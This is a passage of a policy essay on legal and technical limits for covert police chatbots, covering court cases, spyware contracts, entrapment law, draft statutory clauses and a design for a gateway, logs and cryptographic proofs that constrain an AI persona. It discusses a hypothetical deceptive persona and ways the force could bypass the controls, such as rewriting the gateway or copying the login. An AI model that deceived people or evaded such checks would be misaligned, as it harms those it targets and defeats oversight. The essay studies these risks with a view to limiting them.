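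The decree also expressly covers persuasion, unlike the other limits discussed here. The city may not "disrupt, discredit, interfere with or otherwise harass" people who exercise their right to free speech, or try to provoke disagreement among them. Such rules would have barred an FBI agent from sending the anonymous letter that helped to end a marriage.

In 2009 Sergeant Timothy Reynolds set up a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" to investigate gangs, and from 2016 he used it to follow protests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2018), he befriended hundreds of people, including activists, and asked about plans for future protests. On a senior officer's orders, he also got into a private Facebook group by winning a member's approval, and learned that the group was planning a protest at the zoo.

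Reynolds worked for the police department's Office of Homeland Security, which had also expanded beyond its original purpose. The office began as a counter-terrorism unit, but a commander who ran it in 2016 and 2017 testified that terrorism took up only about 35% of its time. Colleagues had come to send it anything about activists, and one officer forwarded a flyer because it had "black lives matter" on it.

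The city argued that its real purpose had been public safety, and Judge Jon McCalla accepted that this was the police's overall objective. He still found the city in contempt, because the decree bans political intelligence even as a means to a lawful end. Officers had taken "political intelligence" to mean spying for partisan reasons, but McCalla ruled that "bipartisan or nonpartisan political intelligence is still political intelligence". He found no proof that the police had harassed anyone or provoked disputes, so the part of the decree that covers persuasion may have held.

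McCalla traced most of the breaches to ignorance. Officers' only guidance was a single page in a thick manual, and that page did not define the central term. The decree required the police director to approve criminal investigations that might touch on political activity, but the director could not recall approving any. McCalla thought simple training for two units might have prevented every violation.

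McCalla ordered new rules, training, an approval process and regular lists of officers' social media search terms, and he appointed an outside monitor. In 2020 he had to deal with the city's failure to comply with the requirement for search lists. The city had also asked him to scrap the decree, but it later dropped that request, and the two sides agreed on 16 changes to update the text. McCalla refused to loosen two other sections, including the one on working with outside agencies, because the city had not shown that circumstances had changed enough.

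In January 2025 the judge approved a plan to replace the outside monitor with two lawyers on the city's payroll, guided by three outside experts. The ACLU of Tennessee, the civil liberties group that enforces the decree, supported the plan, but Bruce Kramer, who brought the original case, did not. "They're only going to see what the city wants to give them," he told the Institute for Public Service Reporting for its article *Judge Weakens Protections Against Police Spying, Critics Charge*.

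The handover was due by autumn 2025, but the city did not meet the conditions for it. The decree and its outside monitor were therefore still in place when the ACLU of Tennessee asked the court on 23 June 2026 to open new contempt proceedings. *ACLU-TN's Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (2026) mainly concerns the "No Kings" protest of 28 March, at which officers pepper-sprayed marchers. All charges against the three people police arrested were later dropped.

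The motion also challenges an authorisation that the police issued on 16 April. It allowed them to monitor "all social media platforms" for 90 days to spot emerging threats, and the space for the names of those under investigation was blank. The decree requires a senior official to make written findings on four points, including that the investigation uses the least intrusive technique. According to the ACLU of Tennessee, the form only reprinted the four points above a signature. The city says that the authorisation covers only its inquiry into what happened at the protest, and that such findings are not required. The form's wording, as quoted in the motion, is hard to reconcile with the city's claim about the authorisation's scope.

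The Memphis police did not use the approval process at all in 2016 and were using it badly in 2026. That is some progress, because a defective form is easier to discover than a missing one and can be challenged in court.

### Spyware: limits in a contract

When a private company supplies covert AI, as with Overwatch in Arizona, it can write limits into the contract. Spyware companies have tried this. NSO Group is the Israeli maker of Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and copies its contents. The company says it sells only to governments, and only to fight terrorism and serious crime. In 2022 it told a European Parliament inquiry that it had sold to agencies in 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts in two of them.

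Poland, reportedly one of the two, bought Pegasus in 2017 using money from a fund for crime victims. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Krzysztof Brejza's phone had been hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign. State television then broadcast doctored versions of his messages. In 2024 the prosecutor general told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Many were presumably genuine suspects, but the contract had not kept the program out of politics.

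Paragon, another Israeli company, presented itself as the responsible alternative and banned its customers from targeting journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned about 90 users that someone had tried to infect their phones with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Those warned included Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea. Within about a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had cut off its Italian customers.

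Paragon dropped a government as a client, a harsher penalty than any McCalla imposed on Memphis, but only after WhatsApp had exposed the attacks. The company later said it had offered to help find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that Italy had refused. The government cited national security.

In June 2025 the Italian parliament's committee on the intelligence services reported that the services had lawfully used Graphite on Casarini while investigating people suspected of helping illegal immigration. The committee found no evidence that they had spied on Cancellato. A week later Citizen Lab said it had found traces of Graphite on the phones of two other journalists, one of whom also worked for Fanpage. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

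Casarini's case shows why a contract is a weak limit even when the supplier intends to enforce it. Paragon's terms protected activists, but Italian law makes assisting illegal immigration a crime, and the intelligence services followed the law. A supplier can withdraw its product but cannot overrule a government's definition of crime. If a police force runs a freely available language model on its own computers, no supplier can withdraw it.

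### Entrapment: a limit that needs a trial

When police push someone into crime, a court can refuse to convict. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two plainclothes officers asked around for heroin until an acquaintance led them to a man with no criminal record, who fetched some for them and received a six-year sentence. The European Court of Human Rights held that his trial had been unfair from the start, because the officers had incited the offence rather than investigating in an "essentially passive manner".

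In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out the English rule that police may offer someone an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime but may not create the crime themselves. The judgment covered two cases. In the first, an officer rang a number he had obtained in a pub, asked for heroin, and bought some from the man who answered. The judges upheld the conviction because the officer had done no more than an ordinary customer would. In the second, officers won a man over with cheap cigarettes and kept asking him for heroin until he found some, although he told them he was not into it himself. The judges held that the trial court had been right to stop that case.

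American courts look mainly at whether the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents posing as five organisations and a pen friend spent 26 months writing to Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who had once legally ordered two magazines of nude boys. Some letters urged him to resist censorship and defend individual freedom. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four, because the government had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before its agents first approached him.

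In Jacobson's case, agents patiently used false identities and political arguments to influence one man. An AI persona could do the same to hundreds of people at once, and courts already have the law to deal with it. If Maya, the invented student in the quarry campaign, had told Tom that the others were counting on him to burn down the site office, the judges in *Looseley* would very probably have stopped his trial.

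All of these remedies require a defendant. A court can acquit, stop a prosecution or exclude evidence, and the European Court can find a trial unfair. If Maya persuades Tom to leave the campaign, he has committed no offence, so no prosecutor has to disclose her messages and no judge reads them. Entrapment law would have done little to restrain the officials behind COINTELPRO, because they rarely had a case to prosecute.

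A trial can reveal a good deal about covert policing, however. In 2009 police arrested 114 people over a plan to occupy the Ratcliffe-on-Soar power station in Nottinghamshire. Mark Kennedy, an undercover officer in the national unit, had spent years among the activists and had secretly recorded their meeting. Prosecutors did not give the defence his recordings. One trial collapsed in January 2011, and that July the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of 20 other people, partly because Kennedy had arguably encouraged the plan.

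Human rights law covers some of what entrapment law misses, because people who are never charged can still sue. Kate Wilson, an activist whom the undercover officer Mark Kennedy had deceived into a relationship, took the police to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2021 that they had violated several of her human rights, including her freedom of expression. But she could not have brought the case if Kennedy's friends had not unmasked him, and the ruling came 11 years after they did.

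### Why some limits did better

The table compares who had power over each limit. "Refuse" means stopping an operation before it starts.

| Limit | Who could refuse | Who could punish a breach | Who could loosen the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council surveillance since 2012 | A magistrate | Courts and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Ministers or Parliament |
| FBI guidelines | The FBI | The FBI and the Justice Department | The attorney general |
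| New York settlement | Police officials, with a civilian present since 2017 | A federal judge | The judge |
| Memphis decree | The police director or a deputy | A federal judge | The judge |
| Spyware contracts | The customer's own officials or judges | The supplier | The supplier and customer |
| Entrapment law | Nobody | The trial court | Higher courts or the legislature |

Where limits held or recovered, the agencies could not change the rules on their own. New York's police had to persuade Judge Haight, and Memphis spent two years trying to escape its decree, but most of it stayed in force. The FBI's rules loosened furthest, and an attorney general who wanted a lower threshold did not have to persuade anyone outside the government. Some of the FBI revisions responded to a real danger, but so did New York's request in 2002, and in that case a judge heard the other side before the rules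 changed.

The rules that worked also did not depend on motive. The officers in Memphis believed they were protecting the public, as most SDS officers and FBI agents had, so a ban on spying for political reasons would have caught hardly any of them. McCalla could find a breach because the decree restricts what the police collect. A council official likewise needs to know only the maximum sentence for an offence, whatever he thinks of the suspect.

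Outside approval helped less than one might expect. Magistrates signed the wrong forms. The New York settlement had a civilian on its panel in 1985, but the people it was meant to protect still had little confidence in it. In both New York and Memphis, officers came to copy standard text when giving written reasons for an operation. Approval seems to work mainly when the person giving it knows the subject and somebody else later compares the form with what the police did.

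This comparison is biased because much of what outsiders know about the Memphis police, including the "Bob Smith" account, came out in the lawsuit over the decree. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee noted 2020 testimony by Theron Bowman, a policing expert on the Memphis monitoring team, that fewer than 20 American police departments worked under such decrees. The thousands of other departments may look better partly because nobody has a decree to enforce against them.

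## What should a law licensing covert AI contain?

The limits that held best were those that the police could not change on their own and that did not depend on motive. A legislature can set limits with both qualities when it licenses covert conversational AI. In the EU, such a law would also supply the purposes, circumstances and safeguards that the disclosure exemption requires. The sample clauses below suit a parliament like Britain's, and other countries would have to adapt them.

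The law first has to block the ways around it. British authorities can act without an authorisation at their own risk, and under the AI Act an officer who reviews and sends a model's drafts need not disclose them. One clause can close both gaps:

> Public authorities, including intelligence services, and anyone acting for them may use covert conversational AI only under this Act. The Act also applies when a person reviews or sends messages that the system has written.

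### Which crimes and which suspects

> An authority may use the system only to detect, investigate or prosecute an offence listed in the Schedule. The Schedule may not include an offence that a person can commit by expressing an opinion, supporting an organisation or taking part in a protest. Only an Act of Parliament may add to the Schedule.

The list of crimes might contain child sexual abuse, human trafficking, murder, kidnapping, blackmail, arms dealing, arson and fraud above a fixed sum. The clause leaves out the word "prevent" because the FBI used prevention to justify shrinking groups that had committed no crime. Police could still stop an attack, since people who agree to carry one out are already guilty of conspiracy. Tom's friends have bought petrol, so Maya, the invented student in the quarry campaign, could ask him which night they plan to attack.

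This rule would block some operations that might be justified. Sir John Mitting judged the 1968 infiltration of the Vietnam campaign proportionate, but under this rule a persona could not have joined merely because a march might turn violent. Nor could a persona talk to people planning a break-in like the one at the Brize Norton air base, unless Parliament added serious criminal damage to the list. Police could still send human officers under the ordinary rules. It makes sense to restrict software more tightly because it is so cheap that police don't need to choose targets.

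Many new schemes are old offences, so a closed list may age better than its critics usually claim. Somebody who threatens a teenager with an AI-generated picture is still a blackmailer. A flexible standard lasts longer but leaves the police to interpret it. For example, a German draft law of 2026 on police data analysis covers offences that are of considerable importance in the individual case, according to WisteV (2026), an association of lawyers who specialise in white-collar crime. That standard would work well on top of a list, so that an offence had to be listed and the particular case had to be serious. I worry less about the list ageing than about it growing one offence at a time, as in Volokh's small steps. A later parliament could also repeal the bar on opinion offences.

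> Before the system contacts anyone, the authority must hold specific facts that give reasonable grounds to suspect (a) a particular person or account of a listed offence, or (b) that people regularly commit listed offences in a particular online place. Under (b), the system must wait until someone in that place approaches it or advertises such an offence. Opinions, lawful memberships and presence at a protest do not count as such facts.

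The word "regularly" matters because a rule about places used "mainly" for crime would have kept the first Sweetie out of the chat rooms, where only about one in twenty of the people who talked to her offered to pay. Police copying the LURE experiment on Telegram would need more evidence than its researchers had, because the researchers never saw a fraud. Complaints from victims that named the channels would probably be enough.

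In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police may not use deeply intrusive covert methods on the "mere possibility", based mainly on intuition, of learning something useful.

### A judge for each operation

A judge must approve the operation before any conversation begins. The approval must state the offence, the suspects or online location, the persona, the maximum number of people the system may talk to, and an end date within three months. A lawyer independent of the authority must argue against approval. Each renewal needs stronger grounds than the last.

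Much of this clause comes from a German case about human agents. Members of organisations under surveillance challenged the law governing Bavaria's domestic intelligence service, and the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) found the law's rules on undercover officers and informants unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that an officer interferes with people's rights by exploiting their legitimate expectations about who they are talking to, and why, to obtain personal information, but not merely by talking to them under a false name. The interference is more serious when the contact is longer and closer, so an officer who attends a general meeting once a month intrudes much less than one in intense daily contact with a few people.

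The court held that the legislature must set a threshold that rises the longer an operation lasts, and must define whom the agents may target. An independent body must approve the operation beforehand, and again if it is long. The judges made an exception for brief operations that are unlikely to create trust. Until Bavaria changed its law, they capped deployments at six months unless an operation was essential for investigating a group intent on particularly serious crimes.

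The court did not consider chatbots, but its reasoning rests on the betrayal of trust, so it would be hard to limit to human agents. Maya can talk to every member of a campaign every day, which puts all of them near the severe end of the scale. LURE's conversations had a median of three rounds and would probably have fallen under the exception for brief operations. Police may face a stricter standard than Bavaria's intelligence service did. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, *Bavarian Protection of the Constitution Act unconstitutional in part* (2022), intelligence services may start from a looser threshold because they lack police powers to act on what they find.

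The cap on the number of people is an addition that human agents never needed, because their working hours set one.

Sceptics will object that judges approve nearly everything, and the British figures support this. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that Judicial Commissioners considered about 7,200 warrants and similar requests and refused 13. They asked for clarification in 93 cases, and in most of these the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. These figures don't show how many weak applications the police never sent. COINTELPRO was a disgrace even though FBI headquarters turned down more than a quarter of the actions proposed under it.

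A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of an approver. It matters more whether the approver shares the applicant's aims and hears opposing arguments, which is why the clause includes an opposing lawyer. Renewals should also be better decisions than first approvals, because the approver can examine what the operation has done. In Britain, inspectors already examine an undercover operation before a Judicial Commissioner decides whether to renew it at twelve months. With a chatbot, the judge could also read the conversations.

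### Elicitation only

> The system may ask questions, listen and say what its cover requires. It may not argue for or against a political, religious or social view. It may not encourage or discourage a vote, membership of a lawful organisation or attendance at a protest. It may not suggest or encourage an offence, but it may urge a person not to commit one. No authority may judge the system's success by a change in anyone's views.

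Under this rule Maya can tell Tom that she hates the quarry too, because otherwise she would not be convincing as a campaigner. She can't ask him to come on Saturday or tell him that the campaign is full of hotheads. If he has second thoughts about the fire, she can tell him to listen to them. The rule applies to what the system writes, so a court would not have to establish the officer's intent. Inspectors can check the sentence about success against budgets and progress reports, where officials are often franker than in their instructions.

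Some cases will be difficult. For example, a persona that agrees warmly with everything Tom says may strengthen his opinions without ever arguing for them, and no wording of the law will fully solve this problem.

California's bot law already regulates persuasion in sales and elections. A proposed bill, AB 410, would extend the law's disclosure duty to anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. The elicitation rule covers more subjects than the existing law but binds fewer parties.

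The hardest objection to the clause is that it would rule out secret deradicalisation. A chatbot that talked a young man out of a violent movement would be persuading him and also preventing crime. The clause already lets the system urge anybody not to commit an offence, so the state gives up only the ability to persuade people who have alarming opinions but no plan. Some of them will go on to hurt someone, and a secret chat might have stopped one of them. But the FBI and the Home Office's counter-extremism unit also ended up working on this group, and nobody has found a way to define it that leaves out people who will never hurt anyone.

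The state can use open methods with this group, such as youth workers who give their real names. If a government obtained evidence that secrecy works better, it could ask Parliament for a separate law on secret persuasion, and MPs could debate it under that name.

### Political groups

If a suspect belongs to a political party, trade union, religious body, news organisation or campaign group, the judge must find that no other method would work. The system may talk only to the suspect, and may not join the organisation's private groups or hold office in it. The authority must delete what it learns about other members' opinions.

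British law gives journalists extra protection. Police who are likely to obtain journalistic material through an informant need approval from someone more senior than usual, and a Judicial Commissioner must consider any warrant application that concerns a journalist's source. IPCO counted 106 applications in 2024 to identify a journalist's source, so the extra step evidently does not prevent such work. A similar step for campaign groups would still let police investigate a campaigner who is planning arson, but would stop them from collecting everyone else's views in the process.

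A gang could call itself a campaign group, so the judge would have to look at what it actually does, and would sometimes make mistakes.

### No transfer, and the re-collection test

> Only the authority named in the approval may operate the system. The authority may not lend, sell or copy the system, its personas or its instructions to another body. A transcript may be used for a new purpose only if a judge could approve a new operation under this Act to obtain it for that purpose.

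A ban on all sharing could let a trafficker go free because the evidence emerged in an arson investigation. The last sentence of the clause therefore adapts a test from the German judgment of 2016, which concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office's powers to avert terrorist attacks. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament had challenged these powers, in force since 2009, including the rules for passing data to other authorities.

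German judges used to ask whether a new use of data was "incompatible" with the purpose for which police had collected it. They now ask whether, if police did not already have the data, the constitution would allow them to collect it for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means. This more concrete test is called hypothetical re-collection.

The test does not apply while the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same interests. For any other use, the new crime or danger must be serious enough to justify such intrusive collection. Police don't have to prove the original degree of danger again, and a concrete lead is normally enough. But data from bugged homes and hacked devices must meet the full original threshold again. Justice Eichberger, who dissented, accepted many of the general standards but thought the majority had left the legislature too little room.

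Suppose a judge approved Maya to investigate the planned arson. In the chat, Tom also says that his cousin sells handguns, that a fellow campaigner claims disability benefit while working in a bar, and that forty people will occupy the council offices on Friday.

The detectives can use the transcript against Tom and his friends, and also in another arson case of the same kind. The firearms squad can have the passage about the cousin, because arms dealing is at least as serious and the passage is a concrete lead. The benefits office can't have the passage about the campaigner, because no judge would let an undercover agent befriend people over a small benefit fraud. The office's lack of undercover agents would make no difference, because the court does not require the recipient to have the same powers.

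The public order unit can't have the plan for Friday, because an occupation of this kind is at most a minor offence. The domestic intelligence service would need facts showing that the campaign itself warrants surveillance, and opposition to a quarry doesn't show that. Analysts also couldn't feed the whole conversation into a search tool to see what turned up. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applied purpose limitation to automated analysis of stored police data as well. A detective who has read about Friday cannot forget it, so the rule works best if the people reading the transcripts don't also police demonstrations.

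The test is weaker outside Germany because German judges measure the new use against the constitution, whereas the sample clause measures it against the Act. If the Schedule included every offence, as the AI Act's exemption does, the benefits office would get its passage. The test also covers only data. A force could start a second Maya in a lawful campaign without transferring any messages, so the clause bars transfer of the system too.

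Germany's experience suggests that the test works only when people are prepared to keep suing. The powers that the Federal Constitutional Court judged in 2016 had been in force for seven years. Parliament rewrote them in 2017 to comply, but in its *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) the court again found parts unconstitutional. Bavaria reformed its law in 2023 after the undercover ruling, according to *Bavarian Secret Service Act* by GFF, the civil liberties group that brought the case.

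The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a bill on digital investigation, would allow automated analysis across separate criminal cases. The German Bar Association (DAV) lists biometric matching against public internet data as the bill's other new power. The justice ministry's draft (BMJV 2026) describes platforms that would link police files from both crime prevention and prosecution. On such platforms, a chat transcript collected for one purpose might be used for another without anyone noticing. The ministry has a fair reason for wanting them, since officers now search many separate systems one at a time, which wastes staff time and risks losing information. The detectives' association BDK (2026) also welcomes the draft's attempt to let police use data quickly and with legal certainty. WisteV accepts the aim but sees considerable constitutional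 and EU-law defects.

Europe as a whole is also moving away from a no-transfer rule. A proposal would give Europol, the EU's police agency, unprecedented access to personal data on current and potential cross-border investigations, according to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

### Expiry and sanctions

> This Act expires three years after it comes into force, and ministers may not extend it. Before any vote on a new Act, the government must publish the number of operations, people contacted, charges, convictions and breaches.

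An expiry date achieves little if officials can renew in private, as the Home Office did every year with the Special Demonstration Squad (SDS). Public votes are better but not reliable. Britain's "temporary" Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 lasted in successive versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000, but an American power to collect business records under the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 because Congress did not agree to renew it. A vote is probably a stronger check when MPs have figures. A law requiring them would have made Massive Blue, the company behind Overwatch, supply the number of arrests that it refused to give reporters.

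> A court must exclude evidence from an operation that no judge approved, and may exclude evidence obtained through any other breach. Anyone the system contacted in breach of this Act may claim at least £5,000 without proving loss. An official who knowingly orders a forbidden use commits an offence. After a serious breach, a judge may suspend the authority's use of the system for up to a year.

Automatically excluding all tainted evidence could free a child abuser because of a clerical error, so the clause lets the court decide whether to admit evidence after a minor breach. The fixed payment is for people like Tom, if Maya talks him out of a lawful campaign. He would have no trial at which to complain, and would struggle to put a monetary value on his lost enthusiasm. He would still have to find out what had happened before he could claim, and the payment does not solve that problem.

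A weaker approach is to leave discipline to the agency. Under a 2026 bill in the Utah Legislature, each police agency's policy would list the permitted AI tools and uses, and the settings that staff may not switch off. The policy would also have to warn staff that the head of the agency may discipline them for a breach. This would deal with a careless officer, but not with an agency head who ordered the breach.

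### The provisions tested on four cases

The table shows how each provision might have affected past cases if it had also covered human officers and their letters, assuming officials would have been about as law-abiding as they were. "Stopped" and "slowed" refer to the spread beyond crime. The entries are judgements, since nobody can rerun the cases.

| Provision | SDS | COINTELPRO | Minneapolis | Overwatch |
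|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of offences | Stopped in most groups | Stopped, except against violent Klan groups | Nothing, as officers were not pursuing crimes | Stopped the protest personas but not the child decoy |
| Suspicion based on facts | Stopped in most groups | Stopped for most targets | Nothing | Slowed, though software could still scan social media |
| A judge for each operation | Slowed | Slowed, as agents could relabel operations as investigation | Slowed, if officers had asked | Slowed |
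| Elicitation only | Nothing, as officers mostly reported | Stopped the letters and mailings | Stopped the message to the NAACP but not the watching | Stopped the protest recruiter from recruiting |
| Protection for political groups | Slowed, and kept officers from becoming treasurers | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed |
| No transfer | Stopped the reports to the Security Service | Nothing, as the FBI did the work itself | Nothing | Slowed, as the county would have had to run the personas |
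| Expiry and a fresh vote | Slowed, and perhaps ended the squad | Slowed | Nothing, as a false account needs no budget | Slowed |
| Sanctions | Nothing before exposure | Nothing before exposure | Slowed | Nothing so far |

The closed list and the suspicion rule are most effective against the SDS and Overwatch, where someone had to choose which groups to approach. The elicitation rule adds almost nothing in the SDS's case, but it is the only provision aimed directly at what the FBI did to people. Minneapolis is the most discouraging case. Its officers seem not to have consulted any legal purpose, let alone stretched one, and opening a false account took them minutes. An AI persona is nearly as easy to set up, so officers in a force that already has the software could do the same under any statute.

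### What legislators have proposed

American bills mostly require police to document and disclose their use of AI. New York's S 10425 would make police agencies list the AI they use in criminal investigations and publish a policy for it, according to Legilist's *S 10425* (2026). The bill has been in committee since May. Wooten's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 November that state lawmakers were still weighing how much oversight the public needs. A bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) covers AI broadly, including anything that generates a lead, and would require officers to disclose its use in their reports.

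These duties would be useful. Pinal County's elected board would have learned more from an inventory than it did from the sheriff's office. But an agency could publish a complete inventory and still send a persona into a student group.

Janoski (2026) reported in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* that the sponsors of the New Jersey legislation want to understand how police use the technology before they decide on restrictions. This order is sensible for most technology but risky for covert AI, because agencies will have bought the software and trained their staff by the time the legislature is ready to act.

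California has come closest to limiting elicitation itself, though its bill is about human officers. In "Perkins operations", undercover officers draw information out of suspects who don't know whom they are talking to. The legislature passed AB 1905 to restrict these operations on people under 26, out of concern about coerced confessions and racial disparities (Santa Monica Daily Press, *California Restricts Undercover Police Operations Targeting Youth*, 2026). The bill had reached the governor's desk by the end of August (Mihalovich, *California may restrict undercover police operations targeting youth*, 2026). Like the sentence threshold for British councils, an age limit is useful because an officer can check it before starting.

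Laws on commercial chatbots don't fill the gap. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts bills in American legislatures into disclosure, age checks, content safety, harm prevention, data protection and liability, with no separate category for deception by the state.

### Should the law ban covert AI instead?

A complete ban would be much simpler. Any hidden police chatbot would be illegal, so nobody would have to argue about whether an offence was on the list or whether Maya had pressed an opinion too hard. No agency would buy the software, so costs would never start to fall in the way Volokh describes. The public benefits are also unproven so far, since people typed the messages for most of the successful decoys.

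Police could still use some AI under a ban, such as the software that makes Connecticut officers look younger. SCSP, which favours AI in espionage, also centres its recommendations on a "human-machine team" that supports the case officer.

The argument against a ban is that there are far more offenders than detectives can talk to without automation. A chatbot that waits to be approached, and talks only to adults who want sex with a child, poses little risk to political dissent because soliciting a child is almost never a form of protest. Refusing to use it means leaving some children with their abusers for longer. A ban also might not last. After a terrible case, a parliament could repeal it within days and replace it with something as loose as the AI Act's exemption, without the safeguards it could have drafted in calmer conditions.

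The choice between a licence and a ban depends on how far one trusts the legislature to keep the list of offences closed. A country could start by licensing decoys that never write first, for child sexual abuse alone, and add a second offence only after the three-year vote. If a parliament is unwilling to pass the elicitation rule and the no-transfer rule, a ban is the better law, because without them the licence would permit most of what the FBI did.

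## Which limits can be built into the system?

A better statute would probably not have stopped the Minneapolis officers, but software can block a message whether or not the officer knows the law. A police force could therefore buy a covert chatbot that cannot message anyone without a judge's permission. Engineers could build one from standard parts, most of which banks and software companies already use.

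### A gateway between the model and the suspect

Suppose a judge approves an operation against Tom, the quarry campaigner who may be planning arson. She signs an electronic file that lists the offence, the accounts of Tom and his two friends, the topics Maya may raise, Maya's cover story and an end date. The judge makes her digital signature with a private key that only she holds, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that she signed exactly this file. If a detective adds a fourth account, the signature no longer matches.

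The language model that writes Maya's lines has no login for her account. It can only pass drafts to a separate program, the gateway, which holds the login and controls the only route to the messaging service. The gateway runs five checks on each draft.

| Check | How the gateway decides | A message it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and end date | Tests the file against the judge's public key and the clock | Anything Maya writes after the authorisation ends |
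| Recipient | Looks for the account in the file | A greeting to another campaigner, or a post in the group chat |
| First contact, where the file names an online place instead of a person | Looks at the chat history | An opening message to a stranger |
| Topic | A second model reads the draft | A question about who Tom will vote for |
| Persuasion | A second model reads the draft | Advice that Tom would be happier out of the campaign |

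The checks on signature, recipient and first contact are exact, so a correctly written program will get them right every time. Topic and persuasion require judgement, and the second model will sometimes get them wrong.

The force owns the computer, so it could rewrite the gateway. To make this harder, the designers can encrypt Maya's login and give the key to an outside body, such as the commissioner who inspects undercover work. The gateway then has to request the key from the commissioner's server every hour, and the server supplies it only if the authorisation is still valid and the last hour's records have arrived. An engineer in the force could still copy the login while it is decrypted. The commissioner could prevent that by keeping the login and sending the messages himself, but his office would then be taking part in operations it is supposed to inspect.

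The outside key also creates a new way for an operation to fail. If the commissioner's server goes down just as Tom is about to name the night of the fire, Maya stops replying. The force would need a way for an officer to take over by hand, under the rules for human undercover work, and the system should record every takeover.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The gateway writes each message to an append-only log before sending it. The log should also hold Tom's replies, the drafts the gateway rejected and every change to Maya's instructions.

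The log relies on hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

A Merkle tree lets the commissioner store one fingerprint for the whole log instead of one for every message. The gateway hashes the messages' fingerprints together in pairs, then does the same with the results until only one, the root, is left. This takes three rounds for eight messages and twenty for a million. The commissioner saves the root every hour. If the force later deletes Maya's advice to Tom, the log will no longer produce the root he saved. The force can also prove that a message belongs to the log by handing over the message and about twenty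 fingerprints, so Tom's lawyer could verify a line of the transcript without seeing anyone else's chats.

The force can keep a permanent log and still meet its duty to delete what bystanders say by keeping a fingerprint (a hash) of each message and deleting the message itself. However, a short message is easy to guess from its fingerprint, since anyone can hash the word "yes" and compare. The gateway should therefore add a long random number to each message before hashing it. The result, which cryptographers call a commitment, hides the message and prevents whoever made it from substituting a different message later. Once the force deletes the message and its random number, nobody can work out the message from the commitment.

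Encryption could also limit what detectives read. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes an earlier protocol that takes in encrypted records about many people and decrypts only those about a warrant's targets. In a group chat, it would let detectives read Tom's messages but not those of the rest of the campaign.

### Publishing proofs while the case stays secret

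Commitments also let the public check a secret process. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects do not find out, and many stay sealed because the courts forget them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed a public cover sheet with basic facts about each order. The MIT researchers wanted to give the public stronger assurance than the cover sheet would, while revealing less.

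In their design, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public append-only ledger, along with the date the seal ends. The agency that takes the order to a company posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request concerns the same account as the judge's order. The proof reveals nothing else. The company does the same for the data it supplies. Anyone can check the proofs immediately, and when the seal ends the judge can open her commitment.

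The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 on suspicion of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under this system he could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order.

A proof that points to one order might reveal which judge approved the order and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which. In the researchers' tests, such a proof took at most a couple of minutes to make and about a third of a second to check.

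The courts can also publish totals without telling one another their own figures. Suppose three courts approved 7, 2 and 4 operations. Each court splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one number to each of three servers.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 20 | 5 | −18 | 7 |
| Court B | −9 | 14 | −3 | 2 |
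| Court C | 6 | −11 | 9 | 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 8 | −12 | 13 |

The servers publish only their sums, which add up to the correct total, 13. Real systems draw the numbers from an enormous range, so a single number reveals nothing. Frankle and colleagues proposed twelve servers, one for each federal appeals court involved, and the figures stay secret as long as one of the twelve is honest. Their software added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in less than 20 seconds. It was a proof of concept, and Smith told MIT's computer science laboratory (MIT CSAIL, 2018) that he hoped court administrators would take up the idea.

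The method would suit covert AI. A judge would post a commitment to Maya's authorisation, and the gateway would post a proof that each person she wrote to was on the judge's list. The public would learn how many operations there were and that each had stayed within its list, while Tom would learn nothing. In a small town, even learning that a judge had approved something might alert him, so courts could post entries as a group.

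But the ledger records only what people post. In the American system, the company sees the agency's request and can report one that does not match the order. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company could collude to post nothing or to post a consistent set of lies, and they leave it to the trial judge to ask for the paperwork. No company can check a police chatbot this way, because the messaging service does not know which users are personas. The commissioner with the outside key would have to do the checking, so he matters more here than anyone comparable in the original design.

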